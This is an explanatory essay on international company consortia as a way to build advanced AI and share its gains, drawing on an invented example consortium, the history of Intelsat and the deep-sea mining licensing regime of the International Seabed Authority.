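# Company consortia under international oversight as a way to build advanced AI and share its benefits

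## What the model is and which choices define it

In a company consortium under international oversight, private companies build and deploy the most advanced AI systems within a framework that several states own, license or supervise. The arrangement also includes rules for sharing some of the gains with people outside the companies and their home countries. Nobody has set up such a consortium for AI. Proposals for one borrow from older bodies, such as Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964, and Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries.

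Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. That work requires compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems, and produces model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model, so custody of the weights is very important in these designs. A consortium is a body through which several companies, or companies and states, jointly own or run a project while remaining separate organisations. Many of the proposals anticipate AGI (artificial general intelligence), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from the research organisation Forethought, uses a stricter definition, under which AGI can do essentially every economically useful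 task more cheaply than people can.

The obvious alternative is private companies under national regulation. Each firm owns its models, its shareholders take the profit, and its own government sets the conditions. A single government could instead run the project itself, as in the wartime Manhattan Project, and other states would have no say beyond what they could request as allies. Or several states could run a laboratory together, as they do for particle physics at CERN. There, governments fund and govern the laboratory, companies are only suppliers, and nobody expects a dividend. A consortium differs from all of these because it needs both companies with their own money or technology at stake and several states with real power over those companies.

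Whether that mixture is an improvement depends on the alternative. According to Forethought's note, an international project would be a better check on any one country than an American government project, and more likely to produce a formal deal on sharing benefits. It would also involve more bureaucracy and more places from which secrets could leak. Compared with regulated private enterprise, it would have a better chance of becoming a monopoly, which would ease the race between developers, but centralisation also makes abuse of power more likely and may reduce innovation. These are one author's considerations, not measurements. Much of the argument on both sides depends on the effects of monopoly, so a reader who distrusts monopolies will probably find the case for regulated private firms stronger than the author does.

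### Five choices, one invented consortium

The designs differ on who owns the project, who votes, whether outsiders may build comparable systems, who inspects the work and can stop it, and who receives the benefits.

Suppose three companies and five states form a consortium with $100 billion of capital. State A, where all three companies have their headquarters, contributes $40 billion, State B $15 billion, State C $10 billion and State D $5 billion. State E, which is poor and populous, contributes nothing. Each company contributes $10 billion. Under the starting rules, the consortium owns the models, and members receive votes and profits in proportion to their investment share, the fraction of the capital they have paid in. The five states forbid anyone else on their territory to build comparable systems, and an inspectorate answering to all five can halt a training run. The examples that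 follow change one of these rules at a time.

If the companies keep the weights and the consortium only licenses their work, companies would find the agreement much easier to sign. But a firm that dislikes a ruling could leave and take its models with it. Profit would also go to the firm's shareholders before states receive any share, so the consortium would have to fund its distributions from licence fees.

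Next, restore common ownership and take away the companies' votes, on the reasonable-sounding ground that public bodies ought to decide.

| Member | Capital | Votes by capital, companies included | Votes by capital, states only | One vote per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | $40bn | 40% | 57% | 20% |
| State B | $15bn | 15% | 21% | 20% |
| State C | $10bn | 10% | 14% | 20% |
| State D | $5bn | 5% | 7% | 20% |
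| State E | $0 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Three companies together | $30bn | 30% | none | none |

If the companies vote, State A needs State B or any two of the smaller contributors for a majority. Without the companies' votes, A has a majority on its own. A two-thirds rule would then require A to win the support of B or C, though the others still could not pass anything without A. One vote per state would let three small contributors overrule A, which hosts the companies and paid the most, and it is hard to see why A would join on those terms. Intelsat tied votes to members' use of the satellites, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*.

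The ban on outside builders matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose a new model turns out to be good at helping people design pathogens, and the board wants six months to fix it. The delay costs six months of revenue under the ban, but without the ban an outside company could also sell a comparable model in the meantime and take customers, making it harder to find votes for delay. The ban applies only in the members' territory, and countries outside it can ignore the ban. Control over compute gives members some leverage over those countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, repeats the common argument that regulators can detect compute, count it and deny it to people, which they cannot easily do with ideas. Under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), states without a certified regulatory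 regime could not import advanced chips.

Another choice is whether the inspectorate can halt a run itself or only report to the board. If it can only report, States A and B, with 55 per cent of the votes, can let the run continue despite an alarming report. The treaty that the 2025 review recommends would have public safety institutes examine powerful models from the inside during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that development paused, so enforcement would fall to national governments. If every data centre in the invented consortium is in State A, a halt order will work only if State A is willing to enforce it.

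The last choice is how to divide the benefits. In a year with $20 billion of profit, State D collects $1 billion and State E collects nothing. If the consortium distributed a tenth of the profit by population, State E, home to 60 per cent of the five countries' people, would receive $1.2 billion. It would still have no vote, so the board could cancel the payment the following year. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, and they separate this claim from any right to a say in governing it. The distinction makes sense in philosophy, but State E's claim to benefit looks fragile without a vote.

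The choices also interact. If outsiders may build, competition will probably eat into the $20 billion, and State E's payment shrinks with it.

### What there is to share, and the risks

Benefit sharing is the deliberate transfer of AI's gains to people and countries that would not get them through the market. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sorts the options by stage of production: sharing the resources that go into AI systems, access to the finished systems, or the money the systems earn.

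They find three motives behind the calls for sharing. The first is economic growth and development in low- and middle-income countries. The second is technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs. The third is geopolitical and ranges from promoting safety standards to winning allies and customers. These motives can conflict. For example, a donor may see a country's dependence on its AI as a success, even though that dependence reduces the country's self-determination.

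Resources include compute, training data, technical talent and knowledge of training methods. States could pool compute and grant access to it, or a donor could pay for cloud computing, which it can scale up or withdraw as needed. Of the three kinds, sharing resources does the most for self-determination, because recipients can build their own systems. It also gives more people the inputs for dangerous systems, and it may add competitors to a race in which developers already have reasons to skimp on testing. Dennis and colleagues also point out that the resources depend on each other, so a country with donated chips and no engineers gains little. Sending chips elsewhere also leaves fewer for the leading developers, which could delay advances that would have benefited the recipients too.

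Access means letting people use systems someone else has built, through an application or an API (a connection by which other software calls the model), or by publishing the weights. It spares the recipient the cost of development and suits companies looking for customers. The main danger is misuse, and the risk depends heavily on the form of access. A developer can monitor an API and cut off a user, but nobody can recall published weights. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), an assessment of AI as a shared public resource, says openness also makes it less clear who is accountable. Access of any kind does little for the roughly one-third of the world's people who lack reliable internet.

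Money is the most flexible thing to share. It could come from taxes, a global fund that owns shares in AI companies, or a windfall clause, which binds a company in advance to give away a set share of extremely large profits. Sharing cash does not itself spread dangerous capabilities, although a recipient could spend it on compute. Getting anyone to pay is difficult because directors have duties to shareholders and voters have other priorities. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid. Someone must also decide who receives the money. Governments may divert it, while giving it directly to individuals lets outsiders allocate resources inside another country.

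Markets might spread many of AI's benefits without help. Software is easy to distribute across borders, and in January 2025 the leading chatbots were already on sale in most countries. But a ChatGPT subscription then cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription came to a fifth or more of average annual income in low-income countries. Prices for AI use have been falling, which may strengthen the argument that sharing is redundant. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues are not persuaded, and warn in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (2025) that current development could leave billions of people without meaningful access.

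### Sharing as an inducement to join

States that agree to limit AI development face a collective action problem. Each gains from the others' restraint but may gain even more by secretly breaking the rules itself. A state with a small AI industry may also suspect that the rules exist to keep that industry small. Sharing benefits only with members gives states a reason to join. A state that would probably lose a race may do better by joining and taking its share of the access, resources or money. Dennis and colleagues compare this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted peaceful nuclear technology while trying to contain the military risk. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggest a similar idea, which they call speculative, of an international partnership that offers its safe technology to countries that accept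 stricter regulation or limits on military AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single secure laboratory under a treaty and gives economic benefits as one reason for states to join even without access to the laboratory's internal research.

The inducement works only if recipients believe the benefits will be shared. A country that gives up its own AI programme in return for shared benefits is worse off than before if the donor later reneges, and it has few remedies under international law. Sharing technology can also backfire. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which a transfer of technology brings a lagging state close enough to the leader that it decides to race after all, a risk that seems lower with money.

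Sharing benefits as an inducement is also in tension with sharing them as a duty. An inducement works only if the members can withhold it, so published weights can't serve as one, and neither can anything the market already supplies cheaply. But if Gabriel and Kasirzadeh are right that everyone has a claim to benefit, then withholding benefits from people whose government refuses to sign needs its own justification.

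The larger difficulty is that shared AI is worth least to the states that already have it. According to the 2025 review of treaty proposals, an effective agreement would need both the United States and China. Neither will sign just to get a cheap API, so they would need other reasons, such as fear of an accident, the chance to share costs, or reassurance about what the other side is building.

### Where things stood at the end of 2026

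Private firms, mostly from the United States and China, lead frontier AI, and no international consortium of the kind described here exists. In September 2026, 22 political leaders asked UN member states to explore a new institution that could set standards and verify compliance, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models, seek UN-backed* (2026). The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them, and the appeal did not itself create an agency. In November, the French presidency announced that seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had signed a text committing them to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. The communiqué included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

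The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) uses the word "consortium" for Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the chips, minerals and energy that AI needs. It reports that 35 countries signed the initiative's declaration on AI opportunity in June. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration in November. These agreements cover supply chains and policy, and the signatories have not agreed to build a model together.

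## Intelsat: the satellite consortium of 1964 to 2001

Intelsat owned and ran the first global system of communications satellites, which relay telephone calls, television and data between distant ground stations. It is the closest precedent for proposals to build advanced AI through a consortium of companies under international oversight. Governments signed its treaty, national telephone authorities and companies supplied the capital, and an American company with private shareholders managed the system for its first fifteen years.

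The United States could have built such a system alone. It had a long lead in the technology, and AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the country, told regulators in 1960 that it planned its own global network. According to Forethought, officials disliked this plan. AT&T was working on medium-altitude satellites, which needed expensive ground stations, and most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, so the company had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. The Kennedy administration wanted to reach those countries before the Soviet Union did and to achieve a quick success in space. It preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations.

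The State Department wanted the system to be publicly owned because that would look better abroad, while the Defense Department thought a private company would be quicker. Congress compromised in August 1962 with an act creating the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat. Telephone carriers and the public each held half the shares and six seats on the board, and the president appointed three more directors. COMSAT (1978) dates the company's formation to February 1963. The company's share offering raised $200 million, and investors asked for more shares than were available.

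According to *Communication Breakdown?*, a legal history of Intelsat's privatisation (Katkin, 2005), the act required Comsat to find foreign partners, give attention to less developed countries and allow all authorised users access without discrimination. Comsat therefore had a public mission from the start, but its shareholders still expected a return.

### The bargain of 1964

The Americans chose to negotiate with a small group because they expected the Soviet Union to stall any talks at the UN and developing countries to demand one vote per state. The European governments bargained as a bloc. They considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology, so they settled for the best terms they could get. Canada, Japan and Australia joined the talks at American insistence, as a counterweight to Europe.

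The result was two agreements dated 20 August 1964, published in UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Governments signed the first. Each government either signed the second itself or named a public or private communications body to sign it. Comsat signed for the United States, and the Postmaster General was Britain's signatory. These signatories provided the money, owned the system and cast the votes. Domestic law governed relations between a government and its signatory, so other members had no say in how the US government supervised Comsat.

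Each signatory had a quota, a percentage that fixed its contribution, its share of ownership and its votes. Negotiators based the quotas on estimates of telephone traffic, including domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which helped the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The founders expected to spend $200 million, so Comsat had to pay $122 million for its quota of 61 per cent, Britain $16.8 million for 8.4 per cent, and the Vatican $100,000 for 0.05 per cent.

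A committee of the larger signatories and groups of smaller ones governed the system. Ordinary questions needed only a simple majority of votes, so Comsat, with 61, could win alone. Fourteen listed matters, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts and the rates for using the satellites, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, which meant 73.5 in total. If the committee had not decided after sixty days, the margin fell to 8.5 for some matters that were urgent for getting the system running, which lowered the total to 69.5.

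Suppose that Comsat had recommended a type of satellite for the global system in 1964 and put it to a vote on the original quotas:

| Members in favour | Votes | At first (73.5 needed) | After sixty days (69.5 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 61.0 | Fails | Fails |
| United States and Britain | 69.4 | Fails | Fails |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | Fails | Passes |
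| United States, France and West Germany | 73.2 | Fails | Passes |
| United States, Britain and France | 75.5 | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 39.0 | Fails | Fails |

The figure in the third row was probably deliberate, because Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 votes between them. Europe, acting together, could therefore delay an urgent decision for sixty days but not stop it. The United States could veto any decision, while its allies could veto decisions on the fourteen listed matters only if enough of them combined. Forethought reports that the committee took most decisions unanimously, and the agreement called for it to seek unanimity first. These unanimous decisions are weaker evidence of real agreement than they seem, because members could work out beforehand who would win a vote.

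New members reduced the founders' quotas proportionally, but the newcomers' combined original quotas could not exceed 17 per cent. The treaty lists the starting American quota as 61.0 per cent, which would have fallen to 50.6 per cent at that limit, still a majority. Forethought gives the starting quota as 60.1 per cent, which would have fallen below half.

### A company as member and manager

Comsat was both Intelsat's largest owner and its hired manager. It drew up the budgets, recommended which satellites to build, chose most contractors and signed the contracts in its own name. The committee had to approve contracts worth more than $500,000. Comsat charged its costs to the members and received a fee on top. The fee was one of the fourteen matters that needed allied votes, so the other members could block an excessive fee even though Comsat could outvote them on ordinary business.

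The allies also wanted work for their own industries. When bids were comparable in quality, price and timing, Comsat and the committee had to try to spread contracts among member countries in rough proportion to their quotas. This did little for countries whose firms could not yet match American ones, and access to the technology was probably more valuable. Contractors normally had to disclose inventions arising from Intelsat's work, and firms in member countries could use them in the system's equipment without paying royalties. These terms did not cover rockets, which had obvious military uses.

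Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965, and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The 1964 agreement had set a target of basic global coverage in late 1967. Intelsat missed that target by more than a year, but still reached global coverage quickly, less than five years after it was founded.

### Shares that followed use

The Americans had gained early control by promising to renegotiate, and the allies expected to bargain from a stronger position once their own technology improved. Talks ran from 1969 to 1971. The new treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), came into force in February 1973. Until then the signatories had owned the satellites jointly. The treaty made Intelsat a legal person that owned the satellites, and each signatory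 held a financial interest in Intelsat.

The treaty's most useful feature for anyone designing a consortium is that it tied investment to use. The formula is in a companion Operating Agreement, hosted by The Aerospace Corporation (2021). Intelsat calculated each signatory's average daily charges over the previous six months, and the signatory's percentage of the total became its investment share. Intelsat recalculated the shares every March, and even a signatory that used nothing had a minimum share of 0.05 per cent.

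A signatory whose share had risen then paid in, and one whose share had fallen received money back. The payments were based on Intelsat's net value, calculated as the original cost of its assets less depreciation and debts, adjusted for any return still owed to members. If the net value was $400 million, a signatory moving from 5 to 6 per cent paid $4 million. From then on it also paid 6 per cent of any new capital call and received 6 per cent of the return. A rich country could buy more votes than its use justified only when another member wanted to hold a smaller share.

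Three bodies governed Intelsat. In the Assembly of Parties, which dealt with general policy, each government had one vote. Each signatory had one vote in the Meeting of Signatories, which set general rules on matters such as access and charges. (Forethought describes this body as voting by use, but the treaty specifies equal votes.) The Board of Governors made most of the substantive decisions and approved budgets, contracts and rates. It had about twenty governors, plus up to five for regional groups of small signatories that would otherwise have had no seat.

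Each governor's vote was based on the part of its investment share that came from international traffic and some similar domestic services. No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the vote. If the United States had accounted for half the relevant use, it would still have supplied capital in proportion to its use, but the ten percentage points above the cap would have been divided equally among the other governors. With twenty others, each would have gained half a point, so a governor who started with 1 per cent of the vote would have had 1.5 per cent.

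A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, whatever their shares. Under the first rule, an American governor at the cap needed at least three others with another 26.7 per cent between them to pass a proposal. The second rule removed the American veto, because Comsat now needed at least three other governors on its side to block a proposal.

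Between 1964 and 1973, the American share of the vote therefore fell from 61 per cent to no more than 40 per cent, and the United States lost its power to veto decisions alone. After that, its voting share depended on its share of traffic, and would shrink whenever other countries' use grew faster.

Comsat's job as manager ended more slowly, because the treaty gave it a contract for six more years, until early 1979. At first Comsat answered directly to the board, where it had the largest vote. A secretary general could observe its major contract negotiations but not take part, and the treaty expressly barred him from supervising the company. By the end of 1976, a director general was to replace him, with responsibility for all management and the power to supervise Comsat until its contract ended. The treaty also promised signatories certain legal immunities.

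### What members and poorer countries received

Intelsat's charges for the use of its satellites had to cover running costs, repay the members' capital over time and give them a return on it. The board had to set that return as close as possible to the cost of borrowing on world markets, with an allowance for risk. Members could therefore expect roughly a commercial rate of interest, far less than monopoly profit. The Operating Agreement also limited the money they had at stake by initially capping net capital and outstanding commitments together at $500 million.

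Tying ownership to use also weakened the incentive to overcharge. If the board had collected $100 million more than it needed, a signatory with 5 per cent of the use would have paid an extra $5 million as a customer and received about $5 million as an owner. Only users who owned nothing, or who had chosen to hold a share smaller than their use, would have lost money. A consortium that sells AI to the whole world could not rely on this protection, because many of its customers would own no share.

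Intelsat charged every user the same rate for the same type of use, from large American carriers to small African telephone authorities. According to Forethought, competitors later forced Intelsat to lower its prices in rich countries, and because it could not discriminate, poor countries got the lower prices too instead of paying much more. Membership was also cheap, since the minimum share of 0.05 per cent came to no more than $250,000 at the original ceiling.

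Many countries joined. UK Parliament's *Special Agreement concluded pursuant to Article II* (1964) lists Cameroon, Ceylon, Ethiopia, Ghana and Indonesia among the eventual parties to the interim arrangements. Katkin counts 44 nations in the partnership that launched Early Bird and 85 founders of the permanent organisation. By the mid-1990s Intelsat had 148 members and 25 satellites, which served almost every populated place on earth.

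Poorer countries received access to the service at the same price as other countries. Intelsat owned the satellites but not the ground stations, so a country that wanted to connect had to pay for a station or let somebody else build one. The equal price was also a wholesale price. The treaty left retail sales to each country's own telephone authorities and did not stop a national monopoly from charging callers far more. Intelsat also had no fund to distribute profits by need or population. Under this arrangement, State E from the previous section's invented consortium would have received a good telephone connection, one vote in the Assembly and almost no cash.

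### Rivals, and the end of the consortium

Intelsat's founders wanted a single global system in 1964, and the interim arrangements ruled out regional rivals. The permanent treaty kept the language of a single system but added a procedure for setting up others. A member planning a domestic system had to consult the Board of Governors about technical compatibility. A member planning a separate international system had to consult the Assembly, which also considered whether the system would do "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. Either body had to make a recommendation within six months, but the member could go ahead regardless. Members did not have to consult anyone about systems built solely for national security.

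The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded Intersputnik in 1971. Intersputnik's *Establishment Agreement* describes an open international organisation with governments as members. A text in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), apparently the founding treaty, allocates channels to members according to their needs and lets the organisation lease any surplus to others. On paper that rule was generous to poor countries, but it was not worth much without a larger network. Intersputnik remained tiny, perhaps because most long-distance Soviet traffic was domestic and Moscow had little need for an international system.

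Serious competition came from Intelsat's own members. Domestic systems appeared in the 1970s and regional ones, such as Europe's Eutelsat and the Arab countries' Arabsat, in the 1980s. During the 1990s, fibre-optic cables took over ordinary telephone traffic between fixed points. By 2000, Intelsat owned 19 of the more than 200 commercial satellites in geostationary orbit.

Private rivals complained that they could not compete fairly with a treaty organisation whose owners were also the telephone companies they hoped to win as customers. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described these complaints in 2005 and added that Intelsat's decision makers had come to favour privatisation because it would let them act faster. With the Cold War over, Washington also had less reason to win over poor countries by satellite. In 2000 Congress passed the ORBIT Act, which required privatisation. Intelsat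 transferred its business to a private company in July 2001, and in 2005 a group of investors bought the company's fleet for $5 billion.

Developing countries were alarmed, especially those that no other international carrier served. To reassure them, the member states kept a small treaty organisation, ITSO, to supervise the company. ITSO's *Chairman Document Combining all TORS* (2026) lists universal service, global connectivity and non-discriminatory access as the "core principles" that the company must respect. The company also signed "lifeline" contracts with the most dependent countries, promising to maintain their service at rates no higher than before privatisation. Katkin thought these duties would remain even if the company went bankrupt. He took seriously the fear that the US government, which now had legal authority over the company, might use sanctions to cut off countries it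 disliked, but he judged the risk remote.

ITSO's position looks weaker than the contracts. It has no satellites, so if the company refuses to serve a country, ITSO can only argue or take legal action. It also depends on the company it supervises for money. In its *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025), ITSO complains of having to renegotiate its funding every year and asks for a multi-year arrangement. When the satellite operator SES planned to buy Intelsat for $3.1 billion, ITSO had to seek an agreement with SES as well (*Coordinator Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5*, ITSO, 2026). An AI consortium that might become a private company would do well to settle its supervisor's budget before it does.

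### Where the satellite analogy breaks down

Forethought regards Intelsat as proof that several states can jointly build a technology with commercial and strategic value, and has developed the idea into a design for AGI. Intelsat does prove this, but operating satellites jointly did not give any member the kind of power over the others that advanced AI might give. France had no reason to fear for its security when Britain leased more circuits, so Intelsat could safely allocate votes by use. If the heaviest user of AGI is also gaining a military or economic lead, allocating votes by use would give more control to the member that the others have most reason to worry about.

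Another difference is that an AI model's weights can be copied. A country that left Intelsat received a financial settlement and lost its say in the satellites, which stayed in orbit under the same management. A member leaving an AI consortium could keep the model if it had copied the weights.

Intelsat could also leave military matters outside its treaty, and armed forces built their own networks. A similar exemption for AI would exclude many of the uses that make oversight seem necessary. Forethought accepts that military applications matter more for AGI than for satellites. It suggests limiting membership to close allies, or giving a few founders full access to the technology and later members less. Either might work, but would sacrifice the openness that brought 148 countries into Intelsat and let poor countries pay the same price as rich ones.

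AI companies would also be harder to bring into a consortium than Comsat was. Congress created Comsat for that purpose, and the American government had a monopoly on the rockets it needed. Today's AI developers already own their models and have their own investors and customers, so governments would have to buy, persuade or compel them. The United States had little technical need of its allies in 1964, but its AI companies now rely on chips from Taiwan and on Dutch machines for making them. Allies could therefore ask for better terms than Europe got, though the bargaining might take longer.

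Europe accepted American control in 1964 because it expected the American lead to shrink before the terms were renegotiated, which it did. Nobody can be confident that a lead in AGI would shrink too, especially if the systems help to build their successors. An ally that agreed to wait five years for fairer terms could find that the leading country no longer needed its consent.

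## Deep-sea mining: companies under an international licensing authority

Intelsat's members owned its satellites. On the international seabed, companies would own the machines and sell the metal, while an international body would decide who could mine and would collect a payment on behalf of everyone else.

The licensing authority is the International Seabed Authority, in Kingston, Jamaica. It works under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which came into force in 1994. The convention makes the seabed beyond national waters the common heritage of humankind. No state can claim any of it, and the financial benefits of mining must be shared equitably among all countries, with particular regard to developing ones. The United States is not a member of the Authority, which has 172 member states according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

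The licensing system for deep-sea mining comes closer than any other arrangement to private companies working under an international body with a legal duty to share benefits. But as of November 2026, no company had begun commercial deep-sea mining anywhere, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026). The Authority's history is therefore good evidence of how states bargain over such a system and how companies behave while they wait for it, but not of whether the system would work.

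### How a company gets a contract

Most of the interest is in polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock on the ocean floor that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. A company may start by prospecting, a general search for deposits. Under the International Seabed Authority's nodule regulations, it must first notify the Authority and must stay out of reserved areas and areas under contract to someone else. Prospecting gives it no rights over the minerals, and several companies can prospect in the same place, as projectfinance.law's *New Rules For Undersea Mining* explains. A company gets exclusive rights only with an exploration contract.

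To apply for one, a private company needs a sponsoring state, a member of the Authority that takes responsibility for supervising it. The company's state of nationality must sponsor it, and so must the state that effectively controls it, if that is a different state. The convention does not define effective control, and members were still discussing its meaning in July 2026. A company can set up a subsidiary in a small state and seek sponsorship there, while the money and decisions come from elsewhere.

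An application for nodules must cover an area large and valuable enough for two mining operations. The applicant divides the area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and gives the Authority its survey data on both. The Authority then picks one part as a reserved area, which only developing countries or the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining arm, can use. Since the applicant doesn't know which part it will keep, it has little to gain from dividing the area unequally.

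Suppose a company with a rich sponsor pays the $500,000 application fee and submits 280,000 square kilometres. The nodules are denser in the east, so the company divides the area into 130,000 square kilometres in the east and 150,000 in the west, the most that one nodule contract can cover. The Authority reserves the eastern part, which it did not have to survey. The company gets exclusive rights to explore the western part for fifteen years, but must give back 20 per cent of it by the end of the third year, another 10 per cent by the end of the fifth and another 20 per cent by the end of the eighth. That leaves it with 75,000 square kilometres, presumably the best ground. To mine there, it still needs an exploitation contract, and the Authority has not finished the rules for issuing those.

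For other kinds of deposit, an applicant can instead offer the Enterprise a stake of at least 20 per cent in a joint venture, with half of that stake given free. An AI consortium would probably find this option easier to copy, since there is no obvious way to divide a model into two parts of equal value.

By July 2026, the Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, explores some of the reserved areas, which earlier applicants had given up for the benefit of developing countries. It does so through two subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI), which Nauru sponsors, and Tonga Offshore Mining (TOML), which Tonga sponsors. Nauru and Tonga may earn something from this, but neither had the money or the technology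 to use the areas alone.

### Who pays for damage

In 2010, at Nauru's suggestion, the Authority's Council asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, what legal risk a state takes on by sponsoring a contractor. The Chamber answered in 2011 that a sponsor must exercise due diligence, which means having adequate laws and enforcing them. It must also meet some direct duties, such as taking a precautionary approach. A sponsor is liable for harm its contractor causes only if the sponsor's own failure to meet these obligations caused that harm. The judges applied the same general standard to rich and poor sponsors because they feared that companies would otherwise register wherever the rules were loosest.

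If a contractor with $100 million in assets does $400 million of damage and its sponsor's laws were sound, nobody has to pay the remaining $300 million. The Chamber suggested a trust fund might cover such cases. In July 2026, many Council members still considered liability a key outstanding issue, and they had not settled what parent companies should promise to cover. A body that licensed AI companies would face a larger shortfall if an accident could cost more than the developer was worth.

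The Authority also depends on the companies for information about what is happening on the seabed. *Charting the Deep* (2025) reports that companies supplied or sponsored most of the environmental knowledge about the mining area, which helped them shape the rules. It also reports that few of the checks are truly independent. An AI inspectorate that relied on developers' own test results would be in much the same position.

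### What the industrial states objected to

The original 1982 text gave the Authority far more power over companies. President Reagan refused to sign it, objecting among other things to the compulsory transfer of mining technology to the Enterprise and developing countries. Most other industrial states signed but held off ratifying. By 1993, enough other countries were clearly going to ratify the convention to bring it into force without most of the states that had the technology and the money. Negotiators then finished the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI of the UNCLOS* (1994), which prevails over the 1982 text where the two conflict.

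| Subject | 1982 text | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners must sell it to the Enterprise, and to developing countries using reserved areas, if the open market does not supply it | Buyers use the open market or joint ventures |
| The Enterprise | Members finance its first mine | It begins with joint ventures, and members owe it no mine |
| Output | A ceiling protects mines on land | No ceiling |
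| Payments | Fixed rates and a $1 million annual fee | Rates still to be set, within the range for mines on land |
| Later changes | A review conference can bind members that disagree | That power lapses |

The change replaced an obligation to share technology with a request. If the Enterprise or a developing country cannot get the technology it needs on fair commercial terms, the Authority may ask contractors and their sponsoring states to help, but a company that refuses faces few consequences.

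The Enterprise lost even more under the agreement. Its first operations are to be joint ventures, according to a summary by Ecolex, a database of environmental law, so it needs a partner before it can mine. The Assembly, which includes every member state, gave it a budget of $794,500 for 2027 and 2028 combined. Its interim director-general attends the negotiations and studies the metal market. Any joint venture must follow "sound commercial principles", which the members have not yet defined. The Enterprise is still only an office and has done no mining for the developing countries that counted on it in 1982.

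Industrial states also gained protection in the 36-member Council. Each member has one vote, unlike in Intelsat, which tied votes to investment shares, but members are divided into groups that can block decisions. Large consumers of the minerals, large investors in seabed mining and large exporters of the minerals each have a group of four, and the developing countries in the remaining seats form a fourth group. A substantive decision needs two-thirds of the votes and fails if a majority of any group opposes it. Three of the four large consumers can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members support.

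The rule is reversed for a company's plan of work. If the Legal and Technical Commission, the Authority's expert body, recommends the plan, it passes unless two-thirds of the Council, including a majority in every group, vote against it, so two friendly states in a group of four are enough to save it. This default strongly favors companies, but it also makes the choice of experts very important.

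### A royalty that nobody has paid

The 1982 treaty let a company choose between a simple royalty and a lower royalty combined with a share of its profits. The simple royalty was 5 per cent of the metal's market value for the first ten years of production and 12 per cent after that. The 1994 agreement dropped these rates, and the Council has not agreed on new ones. In the late 2010s, a team at MIT modelled one option for the Authority, a royalty of 2 per cent in the early years and 6 per cent later. The Council has also discussed an equalisation measure, an extra charge meant to stop contractors that pay little tax at home from gaining an advantage.

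A mine producing metal worth $1.5 billion a year would pay $75 million a year at first and $180 million later under the old simple royalty, or $30 million and then $90 million under the MIT option. Either royalty is due even in years when the mine loses money, whereas a windfall clause applies only to extremely large profits.

The Authority will cost about $15 million a year to run in 2027 and 2028. If it covered that cost from the $90 million, it would have $75 million left, or just under a cent for each person in the world. Ten such mines would still leave only about eleven cents per person.

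Members are considering two ways to distribute the money. Direct distribution would pay each state according to a formula. A common heritage fund would require states to apply for money to spend on approved purposes. The Pew Charitable Trusts objected in July 2026 that applying for money could feel very different from receiving revenue that belongs to a state by right. State E had the same difficulty in the invented AI consortium, where the board could cancel its payment.

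Direct distribution requires deciding how much to favour poorer countries. A simple formula would multiply each country's population by (average world income ÷ its own income per person)^*e*, and divide the money in proportion to the results. If $10 million were divided between two countries with equal populations, one of them twenty times as rich per person, an *e* of 0 would give each $5 million because income would make no difference. The poorer country would get about $8.2 million if *e* were ½, and about $9.5 million if *e* were 1. Economics does not determine the right value of *e*, so states will probably argue for whichever value gives them the most money.

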